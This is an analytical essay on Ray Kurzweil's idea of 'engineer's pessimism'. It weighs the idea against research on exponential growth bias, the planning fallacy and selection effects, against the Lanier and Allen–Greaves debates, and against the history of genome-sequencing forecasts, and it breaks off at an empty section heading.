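# Engineer's Pessimism: Kurzweil's Claim That Specialists Underestimate Their Own Field, and the Evidence from AI

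## What Kurzweil meant by engineer's pessimism

Engineer's pessimism is an alleged tendency of people who work on hard technical problems to become so absorbed in the immediate difficulties that they underestimate how far their whole field will advance. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and has written about the future of computing since the 1980s, used the phrase in 2001 and credited it to a colleague, Lucas Hendrich. He was defending a forecast that machines would have the software for human-level intelligence by around 2030.

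Governments, investors and journalists often ask the people who build a technology when it will arrive. If engineer's pessimism is real, those people will tend to give dates that are too late.

### The reply to Lanier

The argument began with *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay by the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. Lanier attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism" and counted Kurzweil among the believers. He added a postscript about Kurzweil after the two spoke one after the other at a technology event. Kurzweil answered both the essay and the postscript in *One Half of an Argument*, published on the website Edge on 29 July 2001.

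One of Lanier's main complaints was that computers were getting faster while software stayed unwieldy and brittle. Kurzweil agreed that software lagged behind hardware but argued, partly with figures, that it was still improving. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that needed three hours of training; by 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors, the computing speed that a dollar buys, doubled about every year.

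Kurzweil also wrote that Lanier had what Hendrich called "the engineer's pessimism". He argued that an engineer or scientist is often "so immersed in the difficulties of a contemporary challenge" that they miss the long-term implications of their own work and, in particular, of the larger field around it. This might explain why someone is wrong, but it doesn't show that they are, and Lanier's doubts about software would need an answer even if all engineers were pessimists. Kurzweil supported his claim with two cases whose outcomes he already knew when he chose them: biochemists who thought the human genome would take centuries to sequence, and people in computing who saw no great future for the internet.

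Later in the same reply, Kurzweil extended the idea to brain science. He found the same "engineer's / scientist's myopia" "in at least a few cases" among neurobiologists who model types of neuron or the connections within one region. He said that he, by contrast, had tracked the growth of knowledge about the brain as a whole, and on that basis he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years.

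### "Scientist's pessimism" and after

Four years later, Kurzweil (2005) renamed the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he writes of "what I call 'scientist's pessimism'" and does not mention Hendrich in the passage. He repeats the 2001 definition almost word for word. He also reuses the genome and internet cases, but the doubting biochemists now speak in 1990 instead of 1985 and expect the work to take one century instead of several.

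The book adds two more causes. First, Kurzweil writes that specialists fail to allow for the more powerful tools that each new generation of technology will give them. A chemist might estimate how long a job will take with today's instruments, plus a modest allowance for better ones, and so leave out instruments that nobody has designed yet. Second, scientists learn to be sceptical, to speak carefully about current goals, and to seldom speculate beyond the current generation of research. Kurzweil thinks this custom may have been adequate when a generation of technology lasted longer than a human generation, but that it serves society badly now that a generation of technology lasts only a few years.

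Kurzweil does not separate these two causes, though they would affect forecasts differently. If specialists fail to foresee future tools, the error should appear in both their public and private forecasts. If they are being professionally cautious, they may expect more progress than they announce, in which case they should give earlier dates in an anonymous questionnaire than in a press interview.

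Kurzweil left the idea largely unchanged in his later replies to critics. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their objection as doubt that anyone would understand the brain well enough by 2045 to write the necessary software. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) still wanted critics to answer the version in his 2005 book, and he opened by complaining that Allen had ignored its arguments and cited only an essay from 2001.

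*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) shifts the emphasis with a story about Tomaso Poggio, an MIT expert on AI and cognitive science. In October 2014, Poggio called describing the content of an image one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do, and said the breakthrough was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. When a journalist asked Poggio about this, he fell back on doubting whether the ability amounted to real intelligence.

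Kurzweil doesn't apply either of his old labels to the episode. He describes "a tendency we all share" to see a goal as uniquely human until a machine reaches it, and as minor afterwards. Although the story includes a specialist's bad forecast, he uses it to make a point about how everyone judges achievements in hindsight. Poggio also fits the older idea poorly because he almost certainly knew the argument about exponential progress already. Kurzweil had thanked him in 2005 for reviewing the scientific content of *The Singularity Is Near*.

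### Straight lines and curves

Kurzweil's diagnosis depends on a theory of how technology advances, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a feedback loop in which people use the methods of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up over time. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money and effort, which speeds up its progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Engineers then turn to another method, and the overall growth continues.

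Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He calculates that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth continued through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

Kurzweil argues that most people forecast by assuming the current pace of change will continue. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and recommends the "historical exponential" view instead. The mistake is easy to make because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and people judge the pace of change mostly from their memories of recent experience. His 2005 book illustrates this with a parable about a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover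 less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

Kurzweil applied the point to a Nobel laureate who said, in a debate on nanotechnology, that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. He agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but answered that if the rate doubles every decade, the same progress takes twenty-five years.

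The figure follows from crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end. Ten years at double speed give 20 years' worth of progress, ten at four times the speed give 40, and five at eight times the speed give the last 40. The same method gives 20,460 years' worth for the whole twenty-first century, close to the twenty thousand Kurzweil published. This method overstates progress if the rate climbs smoothly. In that case, the progress made after T years is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), and the laureate's hundred years of progress take about thirty years.

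With that formula one can work out what engineer's pessimism should look like in a set of forecasts. Take a forecaster who judges the amount of work correctly and errs only by assuming today's pace. Then take one who also overlooks a third of the work. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, as Kurzweil assumes, their forecasts turn out like this:

| Forecast | Actual time, if the forecaster ignores only the acceleration | Actual time, if the forecaster also overlooks a third of the work |
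|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years | 7.6 years | 10.3 years |
| 20 years | 12.5 years | 16.2 years |
| 50 years | 21.6 years | 26.3 years |
| 100 years | 29.9 years | 35.1 years |

Ignoring the acceleration makes every forecast too late, by a few months for a five-year forecast and by seventy years for a hundred-year one. If forecasters also overlook some of the work, short forecasts become too early while long ones remain too late, and the crossover falls at about eleven years. The one-third share is invented, but a different share would move the crossover without removing it.

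Kurzweil himself limits the claim to the long term. In the short term, he writes, people overestimate what they can achieve because they leave out necessary details, but they underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth. He repeats the sentence in his 2005 book and doesn't specify in either place how many years "short" or "long" means. The 2005 book also describes an opposite mistake, in which people notice an exponential trend and expect too much of it too soon. His examples are the railway boom of the 1830s and the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000. He argues that internet use grew smoothly throughout the bubble and only share prices overshot.

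Kurzweil's diagnosis is limited as a claim about specialists because he finds the linear view in "almost everyone I meet". In 2003 *Time* magazine held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure and asked the speakers about the next fifty years. By his account, nearly all of them used the last fifty years as their model, and he and the computer scientist Bill Joy were the main exceptions. If everybody makes the mistake, specialists stand out only if immersion in their field makes it worse, and the passages on pessimism don't compare specialists with anyone else.

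The claim is also limited in scope. Kurzweil told Lanier that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially, and he described transport as being at the top of its S-curve. By 2024 he was stating the law for "information technologies like computing". A transport engineer who expects slow change may therefore be right. Before calling a field's doubters pessimists, one has to show that the field is growing exponentially and will continue to.

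### Amara's law and Clarke's first law

Kurzweil's sentence about the short and long term closely resembles Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It concerns the effects of a technology, which depend on buyers, regulators and habits as well as on engineering, whereas Kurzweil writes about what people can achieve technically. It also doesn't single out any group, so it doesn't by itself support the idea that specialists forecast worse than others.

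Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, did single out a group. His first law, from *Profiles of the Future* (1962), holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and that one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Like Kurzweil, Clarke trusts experts less when they doubt, but he has different experts in mind. Distinguished elderly scientists have often left laboratory work and sit on committees that survey a whole field, which gives them nearly the view Kurzweil recommends. Clarke's law also attaches no dates, so it doesn't fault a scientist who answers "yes, in two hundred years," though Kurzweil would still object to that answer.

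### Immersion, general research and applied engineering

Kurzweil used "engineer" in his 2001 label and "scientist" in his 2005 label, but both definitions name both professions. His examples include biochemists, neurobiologists, Lanier, and the people who struggled with the network technology of 1985. He describes them all as immersed in one problem, whereas a better forecaster follows the whole field and its rate of change. Kurzweil also presents himself as an engineer. In his reply to Lanier, he mentions forty years of developing software and gives pattern recognition as his own technical interest. A working engineer can therefore presumably escape the habit by tracking the field's rate of change.

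Another reading ties this difference in vantage point to occupation, with general researchers able to foresee a field's progress further ahead than applied engineers. General researchers, in this sense, study or work towards a field's overall goal, such as machines with broad human-level ability. Applied engineers build or improve a particular system, product or component, such as a speech recogniser or a chip.

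This reading is practical because a survey can ask about people's jobs more easily than it can measure how immersed they are. But Kurzweil did not propose it, and it could be false even if his own claim is true. A general researcher may spend ten years on one theory of intelligence and ignore the falling price of computation, while an applied engineer who orders new chips every year may know that price very well. Poggio studied intelligence itself, which made him closer to a general researcher than to an applied engineer, and his estimate was still about two decades too long.

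### Three claims that evidence could contradict

Kurzweil's examples support three claims precise enough to test, because they concern amounts of work and completion dates. A failure "to appreciate" long-term implications can't be measured.

1. Specialists' long-range forecasts come out too late. In a fair collection of dated forecasts, events should arrive before the specialists expected them more often than after. The collection has to include the forecasts that everyone has forgotten, and the technologies that specialists expected and that never came.

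2. Specialists' forecasts are later than the forecasts of people who watch the whole field. The test needs both groups to answer the same question at about the same time. If they turn out equally late, the fault lies in the linear view that Kurzweil finds in almost everyone, and immersion adds nothing to it.

3. The error grows with the length of the forecast and may reverse over short periods. Specialists should be much too late about events decades away, and roughly right or too early about the next few years. An error of the same proportion at every range would point to a general caution, and not to a failure to allow for acceleration.

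## Why close work on a problem might distort or inform a forecast

Suppose a team completes 1/10,000 of a job in its first year, the same share that biochemists had completed in a year in Kurzweil's genome example. At a constant pace, the team needs 10,000 years. If its yearly output doubles every year, it has completed (2^n − 1)/10,000 of the job after n years, which is about 1.3 percent after seven years and 82 percent after thirteen. It finishes during the fourteenth year.

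If output grows more slowly, the same first year leads to very different dates:

| Time for yearly output to double | Time to finish the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 2 years | 24 years |
| 5 years | 53 years |
| 10 years | 95 years |
| 40 years | 300 years |
| Output never grows | 10,000 years |

The first year's result is the same in every row, so the team can't learn from it which row applies. It has to get the growth rate from elsewhere, such as the record of earlier instruments, and judge how long the growth will last. If output doubled every year for seven years and then stayed level, the team would still have finished 1.3 percent of the work by the end of the seventh year, but the rest would take another 154 years.

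The doubting biochemists also look less naive in light of the table. Kurzweil wrote that they allowed for "reasonable anticipated advances" and still expected the work to take hundreds of years. In his 2005 version, the figure is a century. A strictly linear forecast would have been 10,000 years. An estimate of 300 years implies that output grows by a little under 2 percent a year, and one of 100 years implies about 7 percent. The biochemists therefore expected the work to speed up a great deal, but they underestimated how much, since the project finished around 2003.

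### Misjudging exponential growth

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast an exponential process will unfold, is one reason people pick too low a rate. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and steeper growth produced larger errors. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their answers, and people who dealt with growth processes every day did no better than others.

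The bias also affects decisions about money. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that people underestimate how much savings will grow and the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists accounted for many other differences.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, looked for the bias in COVID-19 forecasts. In an online experiment, they showed participants from around the world several weeks of real case counts and asked them to predict the count some weeks later. Participants underestimated the growth less when they saw plain numbers than when they saw a graph. Those in countries at a later stage of the outbreak underestimated it more than those in countries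 at an early stage.

Exponential growth bias leads people to predict advances too late, and the error grows with the length of the forecast, as Kurzweil expects. But almost everyone has the bias, so it doesn't explain why engineers in particular should be pessimists. Wagenaar and Sagaria's result about daily experience suggests that specialists have the bias too, but not that they have it more strongly than others. The closest evidence for a stronger bias among specialists is the country comparison in the COVID-19 experiment, where people who had lived with the outbreak for longer did worse. Countries at different stages of an epidemic differ in many other ways, though.

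The bias is also one of intuition, so an engineer can avoid it by calculating the growth in a spreadsheet, but only if they know what growth rate to enter. Participants in the laboratory could work out the rate from the data they were given, while someone forecasting a technology may have no such data, or may have good data but doubt that the growth will continue.

### Plans and track records

Closeness to a project can also make people too optimistic, a well-documented effect that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People expect their own project to finish sooner than similar projects have, even when they know how long the similar ones took. In Kahneman and Tversky's account, planners imagine the steps of the project at hand, estimate the time for each, and rarely ask how long comparable projects took. Kahneman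 and Dan Lovallo later called the step-by-step approach the inside view and the comparison with similar cases the outside view.

Kahneman saw this happen in a team of his own in the 1970s, when he was working with colleagues in Israel on a school course about judgement and decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote his own estimate, which was as hopeful as the others. The team finished eight years later.

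Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). Psychology students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it possibly could, their average estimate was only 49 days. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers made participants connect their forecast to their past experience with similar tasks. Observers overestimated how long other people would take.

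In these experiments, the people closest to the work gave the earlier dates, the reverse of what Kurzweil describes. But the students could imagine a plan for their work. An engineer forecasting when a new chip will ship can likewise list the steps but overlook the delays. The same engineer, asked when machines will match human intelligence, may be able to list only unsolved problems. The inside view could then produce a date that is too early for the chip and too late for human-level AI. This would fit Kurzweil's claim that the error reverses between short and long forecasts, but experiments on tasks lasting a few weeks can't confirm it for forecasts of several decades.

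The outside view can also move a forecast in either direction, depending on which past cases the forecaster uses. Comparing a technology with earlier engineering projects will usually move the predicted date later, since such projects tend to overrun, while comparing it with the history of computing speed per dollar will move the date earlier. When Kurzweil tells specialists to look at their whole field, he is recommending an outside view based on growth rates, but a forecaster who relies on the record of late projects can also claim to be taking the outside view.

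### Who chooses to work on a problem

Specialists may also differ from other people before they start work. Suppose a thousand students each estimate how long it will take to reach some technical goal. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the right answer, 40 years, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If only the students who expect it within 40 years join the field, the average estimate inside the field will be 28 years. That is 12 years too optimistic, even though the students who joined reasoned no worse than those who didn't.

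This selection effect makes specialists' forecasts too early on average, and publicity can add to the bias. Journalists and conference organisers may prefer people with striking forecasts, and people who expect nothing soon have little reason to seek publicity. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) remarked that technologists had been more vocal than natural scientists about the possibility that computers would soon overtake people. He based this on his impression of friends and colleagues, without a formal count. If he was right, the engineers who spoke publicly about this in 2000 were mostly optimists.

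Selection could also make the forecasts of general researchers differ from those of applied engineers. A student who expects human-level machines within twenty years has a good reason to work on them directly, while one who thinks they are a century away may prefer to build a better speech recogniser. A survey would then find earlier dates among the general researchers even if neither kind of work had changed anybody's mind. Testing whether the work itself makes people pessimistic would require surveying the same people before they entered the field and again some years later.

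### Overconfident pessimism

The idea closest to Kurzweil's is in Luke Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012). Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, often talked to computer scientists about the future. He wrote that they would agree the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He thought these views were inconsistent. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for early dates as well as late ones.

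Whether the two views conflict depends on how confident the scientists were. If a technology has a 1 percent chance of arriving in any given year, it has a 61 percent chance of still being absent after fifty years, so a scientist with no idea how to build it could reasonably say it will probably take more than fifty years. To be 95 percent sure, the scientist would need grounds for putting the yearly chance at about 0.1 percent, which requires knowing something about the obstacles.

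Muehlhauser's main example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Muehlhauser thinks Wright was "zoomed in" on the difficulty, saw no solution, and mistook his own ignorance for evidence that the problem was extremely hard. He doesn't believe Wright wanted flight to be far off. This explanation is more specific than Kurzweil's account of immersion because it shows how attention to a problem could make a forecast too late. Muehlhauser adds that saying "not soon" can feel like proper scientific doubt, although it is also a prediction, and that unfamiliar and abstract things may seem further away in time.

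One commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that scientists are playing a role. Scientists who predict a technology that then fails to arrive look like enthusiasts, but they lose little standing if one arrives earlier than they predicted. A scientist who wants to appear serious will therefore agree both that the future is unknown and that AI is fifty years away, without having worked out a probability for either. Kurzweil described a similar professional caution in 2005, but the commenter's explanation adds that the penalties for error are unequal.

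Other commenters objected to the evidence. One asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser changed the post and explained in a note that he had wrongly accused the scientists he had spoken to of overconfidence, because he could not show this without knowing how their other predictions had turned out. He kept the charge that their statements were inconsistent.

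Muehlhauser had also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away. A commenter called JoshuaZ objected that Yudkowsky had picked his cases, because in 1964 the Moon landing looked a few years off, and it was. Muehlhauser added a note accepting that people can predict some advances better than others, and pointed out that those who followed computer chess could foresee machines overtaking people before the end of the millennium. Another comment questioned the popular lists of failed predictions, which seldom give good sources and may include remarks that were never forecasts. For example, someone who saw little demand for computers in 1943 may have been right about the computers that existed then.

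With these corrections, Wright's case is still an example of how the error can happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. The corrections also raise the question of when confident pessimism is reasonable. One commenter gave the examples of squaring the circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible, and practical travel near the speed of light in the near future, where physicists know roughly what the task needs and how far every available engine falls short. In both cases the pessimist has reasons beyond not knowing how to do it.

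### Insight and steady work

Muehlhauser took the distinction between "grind" and "insight" from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Grind is steady work whose total effect people can estimate. Video games, for example, need art, programming and much testing, and their publishers often announce release dates that are too early but seldom absurd. Armstrong and Sotala's best example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to which a great many engineers contribute. Insight is the discovery of a new idea. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they can't tell how far away the missing idea is.

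Reading a genome is mostly steady work once a method exists, so a growth rate measured over several years helps predict the finishing date. When a goal depends on an insight no one has had yet, a specialist's confident "not for fifty years" and a futurist's confident "by 2030" may both lack a basis. Real problems can be hard to sort this way. One of Muehlhauser's commenters thought nuclear fusion might need only enough steady work while AI needed new ideas, and another replied that the difference may be hard to see before the work is finished.

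Kurzweil thinks a field can be predictable even if its individual insights are not. In his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves, he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics let us predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that individual projects are likewise unpredictable, while a technology's price-performance and capacity follow smooth paths. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints much of the exchange, objected that he seemed to infer that all future problems would be solved because past ones had been.

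The comparison works for totals but not for a goal that depends on one particular advance. If a field produces about a hundred independent advances a year, chance will usually move the yearly count by only ten or so. But an idea with a one-in-thirty chance of turning up each year has an even chance of appearing within about twenty years, a one-in-ten chance of appearing within about three, and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 67. Computing speed per dollar is a total of many contributions, so it suits Kurzweil's method better than the date of a specific discovery does.

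Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show how hard insight is to predict. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested recognising a distant problem by whether easier problems of the same kind also look distant. The Riemann hypothesis was far from solved in 2012 by that test, because even the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that ought to be solved first, seemed out of reach. But the test depends on the methods mathematicians have at the time. A new tool could bring both problems within reach together, and Kurzweil says specialists leave future tools out of their forecasts.

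### Lanier on software

People who know a problem well may also be cautious for good reasons. Lanier argued from years of working with software that faster computers do not make software correspondingly better. He accepted that computing speed for a given cost doubled about every year and a half, which would multiply it by a million in thirty years. But he wrote that programs had grown slower and more bloated as the hardware improved. A decade earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one took all night despite being faster in every respect.

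Lanier's explanation is partly mathematical. With many methods of computing, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the time needed to solve it. For example, if a program compares every item with every other item, twice as many items mean four times as many comparisons, so the computer's speed must double twice to keep up with one doubling of the data. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. In Lanier's laptop, the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of its data connection, so the rest of the machine had to wait for data.

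The other reasons come from how people write software. Lanier called software "brittle" because a small error can make a whole program fail, where a physical object might only bend. Large programs fill up with old code, and pieces written at different times conflict in small ways. Programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that make the next programmer's work harder. Rapid improvements in hardware add to the hurry by shortening the time between versions. Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that better hardware could overcome the other problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he was saying that steady work on chips could not replace insight about software.

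Kurzweil answered from his own experience. He wrote that anyone who misses old software should try to do real work on a fifteen-year-old computer, and that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions. He cited the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in critical care as examples of complex programs that seldom fail. He also said that teams of three or four people at his companies now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or longer to do 25 years before. If four people now do in three months what twelve did in a year, productivity has risen twelvefold, or doubled about every seven years, which is close to the six years he estimated for software in general.

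Kurzweil's estimate supports a good deal of Lanier's case. At the rates Kurzweil gave, software productivity improves 32-fold in thirty years, while the price-performance of processors improves about a billionfold. Kurzweil could accept this gap because he didn't expect people to write intelligence line by line. He worked on pattern recognition, where engineers use neural networks and other self-organising methods, and he argued that these can produce complicated behaviour without becoming brittle. He was right about this, as the strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. Lanier's complaints about hand-written programs may have been accurate, but they didn't justify his view that AI was "based on an intellectual mistake".

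Lanier also objected to relying on trends in general. In his postscript, he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted, and remarked that a pessimist could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo to the failed Mars missions and conclude that space exploration was ending. He also described a 1966 forecast in *Time* that nobody in America would need to work for a living by 2000. Technology and productivity did grow, exponentially by Lanier's account, but people went on working. He suggested that the forecast had missed several things, including population growth, unequal wealth and a work ethic fixed in law and habit.

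Kurzweil replied that his trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier could name any calculating device from around 1901 that gave better value than those of 2001. This strongly supports the computing curve, but does little to support the step from faster computers to a particular achievement. He also wrote that one wrong prediction in a magazine doesn't discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but the same reasoning applies equally to his own use of a few mistaken biochemists to discredit specialists' doubts.

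### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued more generally that a field can get harder as it advances. Allen had founded an institute for brain science, and the brain was their main example. According to AI Impacts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought each route was unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that even a good copy would require knowing how the parts behave, and that AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement.

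In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) used the term "complexity brake" for the growing difficulty scientists face as they learn more about a natural system. They need ever more specialised knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted their claim that closer study keeps revealing more variation in the brain's neurons. Allen and Greaves also thought that progress in such a science was irregular, with long periods of laboratory work and occasional insights that make researchers reconsider what they had thought settled.

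The brake's effect on a forecast depends on how fast the difficulty grows. In the earlier example, the team's yearly output doubles every year. If the job turns out to be twice as large as the team thought, it needs only one more year, so a believer in exponential growth can be relaxed about hidden difficulties. But if the job itself doubles in size every two years, the team needs nearly 27 years instead of 13, and if it doubles every year, the team never finishes. A person doing the work might notice that the job was growing long before the growth showed in any chart of the field's output.

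Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, applied similar arithmetic to machines that design better machines. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which could in turn design one only 19 percent more intelligent. The gains keep shrinking, and together they would only double the first AI's intelligence. Naam considers a square the mildest realistic case, but he reasons by analogy with other computing problems, and nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing intelligence grows.

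Kurzweil argued that the brain is less complicated than Allen and Greaves believed. The genome contains the brain's basic design, and by his 2001 estimate it holds about 23 million bytes of information without the repetition, less than a word processor of the time. The brain's 100 trillion connections must therefore come largely from repeated patterns, chance and learning. He estimated in 2011 that the cortex has about a billion similar pattern-recognition mechanisms.

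This limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but not how long people will need to find or understand that description. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. In a piece on his website, Kurzweil himself calls understanding the genome an "even more daunting process" than reading it, which is close to what Allen and Greaves say about scientific knowledge.

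Kurzweil had a better answer to Allen and Greaves's remark that laws like his "work until they don't". He replied that they had confused one method with the whole technology, and that computing had continued to advance after the vacuum tube was replaced. A complexity brake might likewise slow only one approach, and a specialist who correctly reports that this approach is getting harder may overlook a different one.

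AI developers largely took a different approach. Allen and Greaves had written that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected this within days, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scanning in mind, whereas AI developers trained networks on very large amounts of text and other data. The brain may be as hard to understand as Allen and Greaves said, but developers didn't first need a theory of human thought to produce systems that write software and prove theorems.

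### Telling bias from knowledge

A specialist who expects slow progress may have overlooked the field's growth or may know why that growth will slow down, and the forecast date alone doesn't show which. AI Impacts had this difficulty with Allen and Greaves, who said that progress was slow and the distance great but measured neither in a way that would let a reader calculate a date. Comparable figures for progress in brain science and AI, and for the effort involved, would have helped. If each advance takes more researchers than the one before, and the number of researchers grows more slowly than the need for them, progress will slow whether or not specialists have a biased view of it.

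An experiment could test whether specialists neglect growth. Researchers would show a randomly chosen half of the specialists their field's past growth as plain numbers, the format that reduced the bias in the COVID-19 study, and then ask everyone for a date. If the specialists who saw the numbers gave much earlier dates, the others had probably not taken the growth into account. If the numbers made no difference, the specialists either already knew the trend or didn't believe it was relevant, and the researchers would have to examine their reasons.

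To show whether close work informs or distorts their forecasts, specialists should name the obstacle they expect and say how long it will take to overcome. If they have real knowledge, those obstacles should usually last about as long as they predict, and people should seldom find a way around them. Specialists who work on the obstacle itself should also forecast it better than colleagues elsewhere in the field. If immersion distorts their judgement, they should do worse than those colleagues and predict dates that are too late. The comparison has to include fields that stalled as well as fields that took off, because in a stalled field a biased pessimist and a well-informed one can make the same correct forecast.

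## Genome sequencing, the internet and energy: forecasts outside AI

Kurzweil's main example of engineer's pessimism is the sequencing of the human genome, and he has told the story in three versions. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its chemical letters, and the human genome has about three billion of them. When Kurzweil first told the story, he placed the doubters in 1985. In his 2005 book, he placed them in 1990. In Think with Google's *Transgressive Man*, he puts them halfway through the project, when sequencing one percent of the genome had taken seven years and people feared that the whole genome would take 700. He doesn't name a doubter in any of these passages.

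In the 1985 version, Kurzweil describes biochemists reacting to an announced goal of sequencing the human genome in fifteen years, but no such goal existed yet. Biologists first met to discuss sequencing it in May 1985. In March 1986 officials were considering a schedule of ten or twelve years, and the fifteen-year schedule dates from 1988.

### What the genome's critics doubted

Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist and then chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, called the 1985 meeting. Sinsheimer (1989) recalled in *Historical Sketch* that the mood swung over one weekend from extreme scepticism to confidence that sequencing the genome was feasible. Several participants still doubted that it was wise, because they disliked "Big Science" in biology or saw little point in reading the large share of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Sinsheimer wanted the project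 and wrote after it had won support, so he may have remembered the change of mood as neater than it was.

The longest estimates on record for sequencing the human genome came from an advocate of the work, Walter Gilbert, who had helped invent DNA sequencing. In June 1986, he told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that laboratories were producing two million letters of sequence a year, according to "Early Skirmishes", a chapter in *The Gene Wars*, a history of the Human Genome Project. At that rate, the genome would take more than a thousand years. He thought the time might fall to a hundred years with no special effort, and he used both figures to argue for a special effort.

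Gilbert's opponents that evening mostly attacked the price, which he had put at $3 billion. The geneticist David Botstein warned that a project on the scale of the Space Shuttle would "indenture" young scientists. He added that if the explorers Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be in North Dakota.

David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in medicine, comes closest to the doubter in Kurzweil's story. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when the genome project was first discussed in the mid-1980s, he estimated the project would take a hundred years, and many colleagues agreed. But in his own article, *A Project Justified by Its Public Relations Value*, Baltimore wrote that biologists already had the skills to develop rapid sequencing techniques. He wanted each laboratory to apply them as it saw fit, starting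 with the genes. He had come to support the project by the time *The Gene Hunt* appeared in Time.

The critics of 1990 also argued mainly about money and value, and doubting that a sequence is worth $3 billion isn't the same as forecasting when it will arrive. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, urged colleagues to protest against "a waste of national resources". The Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis told a Senate hearing that individual researchers would sequence the genome without an organised project.

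The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that many scientists in 1990 were "deeply skeptical" that the project could meet its goals, particularly on its timetable and budget. The institute was announcing a success and had reason to play up the odds against it, but Kurzweil probably didn't invent his doubters. He merged them with a larger group who had other objections.

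### What the planners forecast

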